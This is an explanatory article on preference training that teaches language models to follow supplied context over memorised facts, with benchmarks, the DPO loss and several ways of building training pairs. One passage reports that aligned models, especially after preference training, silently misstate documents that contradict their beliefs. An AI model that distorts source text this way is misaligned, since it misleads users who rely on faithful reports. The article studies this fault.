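# Direct preference optimisation on constructed pairs to teach a model to trust supplied context over its prior beliefs

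## What does it mean for a model to trust its context, and what does preference training do?

Direct preference optimisation on constructed pairs can train a language model to answer from a document supplied with a question when it would otherwise answer from what it learned in training. For each question, whoever builds the data produces one answer that follows the document and one that departs from it. Training then makes the first answer more probable relative to the second. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with only 365 questions and their passages. The preferred answers copied heavily from the passages.

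Interest in whether models trust their context comes mostly from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way of connecting a language model to documents it was not trained on. A search component, the retriever, finds passages relevant to the question, and the system adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Any text supplied this way is the *context*, whether a retriever found it or a user pasted it in. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model can state without context because training fixed it in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

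Suppose a museum that closed on Mondays for twenty years has just switched to Tuesdays. A visitor asks a chatbot which day the museum is closed. The retriever finds the new leaflet, which says Tuesday, but years of web pages in the training data said Monday. This is a *knowledge conflict*: the context and the model's parametric knowledge lead to different answers. If the chatbot answers Monday, retrieving the leaflet didn't help. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example: "The capital of France is London. What's the capital of France?"

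To say that a model *trusts* its context means that its answers regularly follow the passage when the passage and its memory disagree. This agreement with the passage is called *contextual faithfulness*, and it differs from factual accuracy. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes output that contradicts established facts from output that contradicts the supplied text, though people often call both hallucination. If a leaflet misprints Tuesday as Thursday, "Thursday" is the faithful answer, "Tuesday" is the factual one, and "Monday" is neither. Training that raises faithfulness will therefore raise factuality where the documents are more accurate than the model's memory, and lower it where they are less accurate.

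Faithfulness does not require copying. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, counts a reasoning step as faithful if the documents support each of its claims directly or the claim follows from them by valid deduction. A true fact brought in from outside fails. (Whether a model's stated reasoning reflects the process that actually produced its answer is a different matter, which *GRACE* calls process faithfulness.)

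A correct answer alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the model may have learned it in training. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) therefore pairs each question with two contexts, one that contains the key information and one that lacks it. A faithful model answers in the first case and says it doesn't know in the second. A correct answer in the second case suggests that the model drew on parametric knowledge. The other common approach is to use a *counterfactual context*, a passage altered to state something untrue, so that following the text and relying on memory produce different answers.

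### How often models override what they read

Published estimates of how often models follow a passage that contradicts their memory vary widely. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage and found that models kept to the memorised answer 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues wrote fluent passages that contradicted the models' memory, and the models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, since a passage with one name swapped is poor evidence for the new name.

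*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) supports that reading. Replacing a bare counterfactual sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the probability of the context's answer in all 31 models tested. The median rise was 0.19, but rises ranged from 0.01 to 0.57, so some models barely changed. The number of passages also matters. When Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages in a 2022 experiment, memorised answers fell below 3.6%.

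The way a claim is phrased affects whether a model trusts it over its prior beliefs. Du and colleagues took 3,462 facts, paired each with a false alternative, and presented the falsehood in 19 phrasings to 18 open models of between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both denied the true statement and affirmed the false one. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals to authority persuaded models more often than average, while reports of somebody else's belief did so less often. Larger models followed the context less than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models followed it less than their base models. There is therefore no single rate at which models ignore their context, and a benchmark score applies only to the style of evidence tested.

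FaithEval's style is about as persuasive as a false passage can be. Its counterfactual part starts from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions with settled answers. For each question Ming and colleagues picked one of the wrong options at random and had GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The true option is that wood is buoyant, but the passage describes the overlooked magnetism of wood, complete with early shipbuilders who used magnetised timber. Automatic checks then tested whether the passage supported the false option and no other, which left about 1,000 questions. The prompt tells the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and the grader marks the false option as correct. (Long and colleagues also test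 on ConFiQA, which supplies both original and altered passages.)

GPT-4o picked the true option 96.3% of the time without the passage, and the passage's option 47.5% of the time with it. The second figure means that the model went against its instructions on about half the questions. The drop isn't a loss of ability, because the first figure counts the true option and the second counts the opposite answer. The task is easy, and people scored 95% on a held-out subset. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 73.9%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an open model with only seven billion parameters, reached 73.8%. The small model thus tied with Claude and beat GPT-4o by 26 points, though both were among the strongest systems of 2024. This fits what Du and colleagues found about size, and a plausible reason is that a smaller model has weaker prior beliefs to override.

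Those models have since been superseded, and two studies from the autumn of 2026 reach very different conclusions about their successors. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) expected a strong conflict effect but did not find one. They gave nine open-weight models small sets of subject-relation-object facts from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia pages and asked for a sentence or two expressing them. In the counterfactual version, the researchers replaced entities with others of the same type, such as one date with another. In the fictional version, they replaced them with invented ones. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. A *judge model*, a language model prompted to grade answers, then scored each output for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

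When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 graded the outputs, counterfactual inputs scored 0.049 points lower than factual ones, or about one percent of the scale. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview graded the same outputs, the gap was 0.177. On 108 fresh examples, Kimi's agreement with human graders was 0.711, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while DeepSeek's was 0.350. A team that had used only DeepSeek would have reported a conflict effect more than three times as large and mistaken a quirk of the judge for a property of the models. Kimi also scored factual inputs higher relative to counterfactual ones than people did, by about 0.19 points on the human-graded sample, which could account for the whole remaining effect.

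Individual failures still occurred. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was told to preserve every value exactly, but when given the false information that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013, it wrote 1620, the correct year.

The obscurity of the facts doesn't seem to explain the small average, at least for the large models. A model with no belief about a Slovak village has nothing to override, and when Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to sort the inputs into factual, counterfactual and fictional, the best got only 54.2% right, where guessing would get about a third. But the large models' results barely differ even when the outputs are grouped by what each model itself took the input to be: 4.94 for inputs they took as factual and 4.92 for inputs they took as false. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or turned low, so the result may not carry over to models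 that reason before answering.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully models summarise documents that contradict their beliefs, including firmly held ones. It used 940 pairs of documents, each document a few paragraphs long and written in the style of a large institutional study. The two documents in a pair shared a template, but one's central claim agreed with what models believe and the other's contradicted it. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a clearly separate disclaimer. Every aligned model (one trained for safety and helpfulness) was less faithful to the documents that contradicted its beliefs, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had the largest gap: it faithfully reported 66.7% of those documents and about 99% of the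 others.

The two studies are easier to reconcile once Zahraei and colleagues' results are split by topic. When they also ran their documents as a question-answering task, the average gap among open-weight models was 30.6 points on health misinformation, social bias and similar topics, 9.5 points on plain facts and mathematics, and 0.5 points on matters of opinion, where models have no firm view. Obscure dates fall near the low end of that range. Zahraei and colleagues also relied on a judge model, so Kochelka and colleagues' warning applies to them, but judge bias seems unlikely to create a 30-point gap on one topic and almost none on another. Recent models still seem to override a text mostly where they are confident it is false, and above all where safety training has taught them to intervene.

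Recent models do not generally resist false text either. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly answered 89.2% of questions that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

The easiest remedy is to ask for faithfulness in the prompt, but this works unevenly. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, an explicit instruction improved faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across fifteen models but made five of them less faithful. When Kochelka and colleagues told their models to treat the input as authoritative, the average score worsened by 0.012 points. Because of results like these, researchers are interested in changing the model itself.

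### The preference loss

The older way to train a model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to increase its reward while keeping it close to where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single, much simpler training stage can optimise the same objective.

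Their argument begins with what the older method is trying to maximise: the average reward $r(x,y)$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, minus a penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Mathematicians already knew the exact solution to this problem:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

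Each answer keeps its old probability, scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation around and write the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

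Now comes the useful part. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options, the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, and it contains no separate reward model. Its building block is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began:

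$$\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss compares this change for the two answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, which here contains both the context and the question.
- $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Together they form a *preference pair*.
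- $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, a set of prompts each with its preference pair, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model.
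- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both answers in a pair, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=-\log 0.5=0.693$. Suppose $\beta=0.3$ and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 (about 7 times more probable) and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3 (about 20 times less probable). The difference is 5, the scaled margin is $0.3\times5=1.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.5)=0.20$. The table adds two more cases. Its last column gives $\sigma$ of minus the margin, the factor that weights the pair in the next training step.

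| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Scaled margin | Loss | Weight in next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| −1 | −6 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| −2 | +3 | −1.5 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The weight shrinks as the model gets a pair right and grows if it gets the pair wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The choice of $\beta$ also matters. At $\beta=0.1$, the same changes of +2 and −3 would give a margin of only 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, so there would be more pressure to keep moving away from the reference.

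Two features of the formula are easy to miss. One is that it measures change from the reference model. A pair that the model already orders correctly starts at 0.693 like any other. The other is in the third row of the table, where the chosen answer has become *less* probable and the loss is just as low, because the rejected answer has fallen further. (Researchers call this likelihood displacement.)

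Supervised fine-tuning, the simpler alternative, uses only good answers. Its loss for one example is $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, so training raises the probability of the given answer, but the loss has no term for any other answer. In the museum case, it would train the model to answer "Tuesday" when the leaflet gives Tuesday. Because probabilities sum to one, some other answers must become less likely, but the loss doesn't specifically penalise "Monday", the one answer the model is prone to give. A preference pair does, by including "Monday" as the rejected answer. If the two answers start with the same words, the probabilities of those words cancel exactly in the margin, so the whole training signal falls on the text from the first difference onward.

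Rafailov and colleagues had in mind pairs of answers sampled from the starting model and ranked by people. With constructed pairs, the builder decides in advance which answer is preferred. The loss has no separate term for whether an answer is true or agrees with the context, so it can teach a model to follow its documents or to override them, depending on the pairs.

Zahraei and colleagues saw preference training do both. They studied Tulu 3, a family of open models whose makers also released versions from intermediate stages of training. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the gap between agreeable and disagreeable documents was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 points after preference training on the ordinary pairs. The kind of failure also changed. On safety-related documents that contradicted the model's beliefs, the share of summaries that silently stated the opposite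 of the source rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. They suggest this happened because the ordinary pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the rejected answers. That is probably only part of the explanation, because when they removed the safety data and retrained a smaller model, its overall gap shrank only from 21.8 points to 20.2. The gap fell much further, from 21.6 points to 10.7, when they rebuilt the pairs so that the faithful summary of a disagreeable document was the chosen answer and reran only the preference stage.

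## How are pairs built from contexts that contradict what the model believes?

The simplest method is to take a fact the model almost certainly knows, change it in a passage, and ask a question about it. The passage's answer becomes the chosen response and the true answer becomes the rejected one. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Context-DPO*. They built a benchmark called ConFiQA, turned its items into preference pairs, and trained four open models on them with the standard loss.

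### From a database fact to a preference pair

Bi and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Kyiv, continent, Europe). They wanted facts that models would remember well, so they started from the most visited Wikipedia pages. Using 41 hand-picked relations, they collected 30,295 triples about 5,042 entities.

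Each single-hop item replaces the object of one triple with another of the same type, for example changing Kyiv's continent from Europe to South America. GPT-4 first writes a description of Kyiv, about 100 words long, that mentions the true continent. A program then replaces every mention of "Europe", including aliases and inflected forms, with "South America". This avoids asking GPT-4 to write the false description itself, since a model may ignore or contradict a claim that contradicts its prior beliefs, which is the fault the data are meant to correct.

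The other two sets chain two, three or four triples, so that the object of one is the subject of the next. The question names only the first entity and asks for the last. In the multi-hop set, one link is false and the links after it are true. For example, if the Indian film *Gully Boy* came from the United States, the currency of its country of origin would be the dollar. In the multi-conflict set, every link is false. Each of the three sets has 6,000 items.

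In one multi-conflict item, the question is who is head of state of the country where Bobby Moore holds citizenship. Moore, who captained England to victory in the 1966 World Cup, was a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III. The altered passage calls Moore an American who "helped the American national team win the 1966 FIFA World Cup" and describes the United States under President Željko Komšić, who is actually a Bosnian politician.

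- The chosen answer, which Bi and colleagues call *faithful*, makes Moore a citizen of the United States and names Komšić as its head of state.
- The rejected answer, which they call *stubborn*, makes Moore a citizen of the United Kingdom and names Charles III.

A program, not a model, writes these answers by filling in one sentence template for each link in the chain. Both answers therefore begin "Bobby Moore is a citizen of United" and diverge at the next word, "States" or "Kingdom". The training signal begins at that word, where the model has to follow either the passage or its memory.

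The automatic editing introduces errors into ConFiQA's passages, so the dataset tests whether a model follows rather poor evidence. The altered *Gully Boy* passage contains the phrase "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the program mistook the word "in" for India's country code. Another passage credits the score of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to Dan Romer and then praises "Williams' masterful work". A model that answers "John Williams" has missed the edited name but hasn't entirely ignored the passage, which still mentions Williams.

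### What Context-DPO achieved

The main score is the share of responses that give the passage's answer without negating it or also giving the true one. Before any further training, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B (Meta's open eight-billion-parameter model) was given a passage attributing *The Silmarillion* to Hikaru Nakamura and answered that the author was "J.R.R. Tolkien, not Hikaru Nakamura". Without these exclusions, that response would count as faithful because it contains Nakamura's name. A second score is the share of responses that contain the true answer. Memory reliance is the second score divided by the sum of the two.

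Training raised Llama-3-8B's main score on single-hop questions from 35.8% to 69.7%. The share of true answers fell from 44.3% to 12.7%, and memory reliance from 55.3% to 15.4%. The main score also rose from 30.6% to 54.6% on multi-hop questions and from 21.7% to 48.9% on multi-conflict questions. On the multi-conflict questions, the trained model still gives the true answer 18.6% of the time, and about a third of the time it gives neither the true answer nor the context's answer cleanly. Some of the remaining failures are therefore probably due to trouble following the chain of facts, not to the model relying on its prior beliefs.

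Bi and colleagues advertise improvements of 35% to 280%. These are relative gains, averaged over the three sets, and they flatter the models that started lowest. Qwen2-7B, the model with the 280%, went from an average of 18.6% to 63.5%, or 45 percentage points. Its multi-conflict score alone, which rose from 10.0% to 54.9%, contributes a relative gain of 449% to the average. Llama-2-7B has the smallest gain, 35%, because it already followed the passage 48.6% of the time. At 66.4% it still finished ahead of the other three. (The 78% reported for Llama-3-8B looks like a slip. The arithmetic that reproduces the other three figures gives about 99%.)

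The test questions come from the same generator as the training pairs, so results on other data are better evidence that the models learned something general. One such test uses Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with names swapped in the supporting passages. Llama-3-8B gave the swapped name in 60.7% of its responses before training and 98.4% after, while the share giving the original name fell from 69.5% to 8.5%. The scoring on this test is looser, and many responses before training must have mentioned both names. The models also improved when the altered fact was given as a one-line instruction without a passage. With one worked example in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multi-hop questions of this kind rose from 56.8% to 71.3%.

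Training on these pairs does not make models follow the context more in every setting. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, tested a Context-DPO version of Llama-3-8B on FaithEval, where false passages argue at length for a wrong multiple-choice option. It picked the passage's option 37.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the model without Context-DPO. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate fell from 56.1% to 45.7%. They graded answers by keyword, so a change in how the models phrase their answers could account for some of the drop, but there is no sign that the models learned a general tendency to believe whatever a passage argues.

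### Does the rejected answer matter?

For comparison, Bi and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone, which had almost no effect. Llama-3-8B rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on single-hop questions, and Mistral-7B got slightly worse on multi-conflict questions. The researchers argue that supervised fine-tuning fails to generalise the goal of following the context, whereas comparing two answers conveys that goal more robustly.

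Attributing the result to poor generalisation comes close to restating it. If that were the cause, the supervised model would follow the altered passages it was trained on but fail on new ones, and test scores alone cannot show this. The test items also look just like the training items, so the test required little generalisation. Training too gentle to alter the model could equally explain a one-point change, and the paper reports only one supervised run per model.

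Earlier work gives reason to doubt that supervised fine-tuning itself is at fault. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) used it to train a model on passages with swapped answers, mixed with irrelevant passages that the model was to ignore. Given a text that placed Roger Waters and David Gilmour in the Rolling Stones, their model answered "The Rolling Stones", while the model without this training answered "Pink Floyd". *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite problem to Bi and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning on counterfactual premises quickly taught a model to repeat whatever entity the premise contained, relevant or not.

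Two later teams compared supervised fine-tuning with Context-DPO on ConFiQA, again with Llama-3-8B. They were Si and colleagues, and Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *ParamMute*. The table gives the percentage of answers that each team counted as following the passage.

| Study and question set | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues, single-hop | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
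| Bi and colleagues, multi-conflict | 21.7 | 23.5 | 48.9 |
| Huang and colleagues, single-hop | 26.2 | 78.0 | 81.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, multi-conflict | 4.5 | 62.0 | 58.2 |
| Si and colleagues, average of all three sets | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 |

In both later studies, supervised fine-tuning scores within a few points of Context-DPO, and it scores higher on Huang and colleagues' multi-conflict questions. Li and colleagues' method, which is also supervised, does better still on those questions, at 67.3%. But neither study reran the original baseline. Si and colleagues trained their baseline on 10,000 of their own synthetic items, some with counterfactual passages and some without, and Huang and colleagues treated ConFiQA as an out-of-domain test.

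The scores are useful mainly for comparisons within a row. On single-hop questions, Si and colleagues report 69.7% for the untrained model, the same score that Bi and colleagues report after training. Si and colleagues accept any response that contains the passage's answer, so "Tolkien, not Nakamura" counts as correct when the passage says Nakamura. Differences in prompting may also widen the gap. GPT-4o's single-hop score is 12.1% in one paper and 52.2% in the other.

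The best evidence for Bi and colleagues' view comes from a more recent paper, *SFAD*, in which Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow its context. On 200 held-out conflict questions, the supervised version still relied heavily on memory, while the versions trained on preference pairs did not. So training on pairs may well have an advantage, but on ConFiQA it is more likely to be a few points than the roughly thirty that the original comparison suggests.

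### Pairs without altered passages

Context-DPO needs a database, a strong model to write the passages, and an editing program. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSFO*, do without all three by having the model write both answers itself. SSFO stands for self-supervised faithfulness optimisation, and the procedure is short:

1. Take a question and a relevant passage. Tang and colleagues sampled 900 such pairs from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and web passages.
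2. Ask the model the question with the passage in the prompt. This answer becomes the chosen one.
3. Ask the same model the same question without the passage. This answer becomes the rejected one.
4. Discard the cases where the model replies that it doesn't know, which both prompts invite it to do when unsure. About 800 pairs remain.
5. Train on the pairs with the passage in the prompt for both answers, including the one that the model wrote without it.

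The last step teaches the model to trust the passage over its prior beliefs. Training lowers the probability that the model, when given the passage, produces the answer it would have given without it.

In one example from the paper, the question is how to clean a computer screen safely. With the passage, the model recommends a microfibre cloth and warns against paper towels and household rags. Without it, the model recommends a soft dry cloth or a microfibre cloth and warns against liquids and chemicals. The second answer is sensible and does not contradict the first. It is the rejected answer because the model wrote it without the passage. Tang and colleagues argue that this design avoids a difference in style between the two answers, since one model wrote both. That is fair when the comparison is with pairs that set GPT-4's prose against a weaker model's. Yet the chosen answer in this example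 opens with "Based on the passages" and the rejected one does not. If many pairs share that feature, training will partly teach the model to use the opening phrase.

The table compares the two methods on Llama-3-8B. NQ-Swap is the version of Natural Questions with swapped names, and NQ-Open and SQuAD use unaltered passages. In MemoTrap, the model must give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, such as completing "If you want a thing done right, do it" with "right". On these four datasets, a response counts as correct if it contains the expected answer. For ELI5, whose questions need answers of a few sentences, the figure is the share of responses that GPT-4 judged fully faithful to the passage.

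| Test | Untrained | Context-DPO (about 5,000 pairs) | SSFO (about 800 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 73.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| MemoTrap | 73.6 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| NQ-Open | 80.2 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| SQuAD | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.0 |
| ELI5 | 59.8 | 66.4 | 71.4 |

Context-DPO keeps a small lead on NQ-Swap, the test most like its training data, while SSFO does better on long answers. But on Mistral-7B, SSFO leads on both, with 86.7% against 79.6% on NQ-Swap and 80.6% against 66.3% on ELI5. Training on 400 to 500 pairs gave 85% of the total improvement. SSFO also helped larger models, though usually by less. On NQ-Swap, it gained 13.9 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 5.7 points with the 72-billion-parameter one. Although all the training pairs were in English, Llama-3-8B improved by about five points on Spanish questions and six on Chinese ones.

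A variant multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number $\lambda$ greater than 1. In the notation of the previous section, the scaled margin becomes

$$\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\lambda\,\Delta(y_l)]$$

so that pushing down the answer from memory counts for more than raising the other. With $\lambda=1.5$, Llama-3-8B reached 82.8% on NQ-Swap and 78.4% on MemoTrap. The usual objection to such a change is that it can drag down the chosen answer too. Tang and colleagues reply that their chosen answers are imperfect anyway, since the untrained model wrote them, and so losing some of their probability does little harm.

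Scores that look for the expected answer anywhere in a response reward quotation. Asked what people often call cultural imperialism, the SSFO model recited the passage's definition, which includes the words "soft power", and stopped there. The words are in the passage, so the response is faithful, but it is a poor reply to the question. (Whether chosen answers *should* copy their source is a design decision in its own right.)

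### Negatives from a model that loses sight of its source

A third construction targets a subtler fault than answering outright from memory, in which the model adds a plausible detail that the context doesn't support. For example, a patient's record might say that a man with pneumonia received antibiotics, and a model might write in its summary that he received amoxicillin. Doctors often prescribe that antibiotic for pneumonia, so the summary may be true, but the record doesn't name the drug. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, wanted rejected answers with such errors, both in summaries and in sentences written from tables. Another method is also called SCOPE, so *noise-mixed negatives* is a clearer label for theirs.

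They first fine-tune a model on half of a dataset whose source texts come with reference answers. For each source $c$ in the other half, they then generate a rejected answer $y^-$ one token at a time, and before each token they toss a biased coin:

$$y^-_t\sim\begin{cases}p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\cdot\mid y^-_{<t}) & \text{with probability }\alpha\\[2pt] p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid y^-_{<t},\,c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

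Here $p_{\theta_0}$ is the fine-tuned model, which is conditioned on the source, and $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the original pre-trained model, which is conditioned only on the words written so far, $y^-_{<t}$. The resulting rejected answer is fluent and mostly keeps to the source, but sometimes continues with whatever usually comes next in similar text. The dataset's reference answer is the chosen answer.

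Noise levels $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. When $\alpha$ is too low, the rejected answer is nearly what the model would have written anyway. Training then does not separate the two answers well and lowers the probability of both, and the model starts repeating itself. When $\alpha$ is too high, the rejected answer has so little to do with the source that the model can easily distinguish it from the chosen answer and learns almost nothing beyond its earlier fine-tuning.

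Llama-2-7B trained with the method scored 65.1 on AlignScore, an entailment scorer with a maximum of 100, for BBC news summaries, compared with 56.3 after supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset. For summaries of medical papers, the scores were 58.2 and 46.9. Overlap with the reference summaries fell from 34.9 to 27.6 on the news articles, but this is not necessarily a loss, because the references are highly condensed and the method aims to stay closer to the source. People also compared 125 pairs of sentences written from Wikipedia tables. They judged the new model's sentence more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 15.2%, with ties in the rest.

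Kebir, Guigue and colleagues (2026), in *RAC*, adapted the method to search systems that ask a clarifying question when a query is ambiguous. They wanted the system to ask only about things that the retrieved passages could answer. Their ungrounded model is given the user's query but not the passages, and they mix it in at a noise level of 0.7. They may need this higher level because a model given the query drifts less, so more of it must be mixed in to produce a clear error. Preference training raised AlignScore from 79.1 to 81.7 on one of their datasets, a modest gain over a strong supervised baseline.

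Training on noise-mixed negatives does not seem to teach a model to trust supplied context in general. When Tang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with this method, its score on NQ-Swap fell from 67.8% to 49.6%. After Si and colleagues used it to train Qwen-2.5-7B on news summaries, the model's summaries improved, but it followed the passage on ConFiQA 47.9% of the time, down from 61.0%. Duong and colleagues designed the method for one task at a time, with reference answers for that task, and it appears to work best within those limits.

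### What the model learns to avoid

What a model learns from a pair depends on how the two answers differ. Chen and colleagues add a fourth kind of contrast with their dataset ConFide. They leave the passage unchanged and split a response into single facts. They then corrupt some of the facts by swapping an entity, changing a number or reversing a relation, and rewrite them all as fluent text.

| Construction | Passage | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What the model learns to avoid |
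|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | Altered | The altered fact, in a template | The true fact, in the same template | The remembered answer, where the passage gives another |
| SSFO | Real | The model's answer with the passage | The model's answer without it | Answering as though there were no passage |
| Noise-mixed negatives | Real | The dataset's reference answer | An answer that keeps slipping into guesswork | Plausible additions and drift |
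| ConFide | Real | A paraphrased or corrected answer | An answer with corrupted facts | Misreporting a detail |

Context-DPO has the sharpest contrast between chosen and rejected answers, but the true answer is the rejected one in every pair. A model could therefore lower its loss without using the passage, by making well-known facts less probable. This cannot fully explain the test scores, because the model must produce the particular false name in the passage to score well, and Bi and colleagues found little change in truthfulness when they asked questions without a passage. However, the data include no examples of passages the model should resist.

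SSFO's pairs are milder, since most real passages are accurate and the chosen answer will usually be the truer one. But they also give a weaker training signal, because where the model's memory and the passage agree, as they largely do about computer screens, the two answers differ mainly in detail and wording. Discarding the "I don't know" replies helps a little by removing questions on which the model has no memory to suppress.

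The constructions also differ in how closely the model must read the passage. In a single-hop ConFiQA item, the model can find the chosen answer by picking out the unexpected name in the passage. ConFide's swapped entities come from the passage, so both answers contain names that appear there, and the model can distinguish the right answer only by the relation between the names.

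## How are extractive and abstractive candidate answers produced?

In the constructions described so far, the chosen answer has to agree with the passage but can use any words. Long and colleagues also want it to be *extractive*, meaning assembled from the passage's own wording. Their rejected answers include *abstractive* ones, which are in the model's own words. They train a model called CopyPasteLLM on these pairs. To make the pairs, they first have a language model write six candidate answers to each question, three extractive and three abstractive.

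The idea came from a pattern in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of annotated answers. Six models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages per question, and paid annotators marked every span that contradicted the passages or added to them. Long and colleagues measured how much each model copied from the passages in its answers to 839 of these questions. The models that copied more had fewer hallucinated spans.

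This is weak evidence that copying prevents hallucination, because it compares only six models, which differ in many ways besides copying. On these questions, GPT-4 had 0.06 hallucinated spans per hundred words and GPT-3.5 had 0.12, while the four open models (three sizes of Llama 2, plus Mistral-7B) had between 0.40 and 0.59. A stronger model may quote more aptly and also make fewer mistakes, without the quoting preventing the mistakes. The two OpenAI models also wrote shorter answers, averaging around 80 words judging from Niu and colleagues' counts, against about 170 for Llama-2-7B. Hallucinations in this task were more common towards the end of an answer.

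Some of the correlation also comes from how the annotators labelled hallucinations. They marked anything the passages didn't mention, even if it might be true, and in question answering such additions were much more common than contradictions. An added detail usually lowers the share of copied text and always raises the hallucination count, so the two measures would be correlated even if copying had no effect. A better test would keep the model and the question fixed and vary only the copying. The hypothesis may still be right. In *CoDA*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) also encourage copying to reduce hallucination, by intervening on the model's attention.

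### Copy coverage and copy density

Long and colleagues measure copying with two numbers that Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, devised to describe how news editors summarise articles. A program reads the answer from left to right. At each token it looks for the longest run of tokens, starting there, that also occurs in the context. If there is such a run, the program records it as a copied fragment and jumps to the token after it. If there isn't, it counts the token as new and moves on by one. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of copied fragments, $|f|$ for the length of a fragment and $|A|$ for the length of the answer, the two numbers are

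$$\kappa=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}|f|,\qquad \delta=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}|f|^2$$

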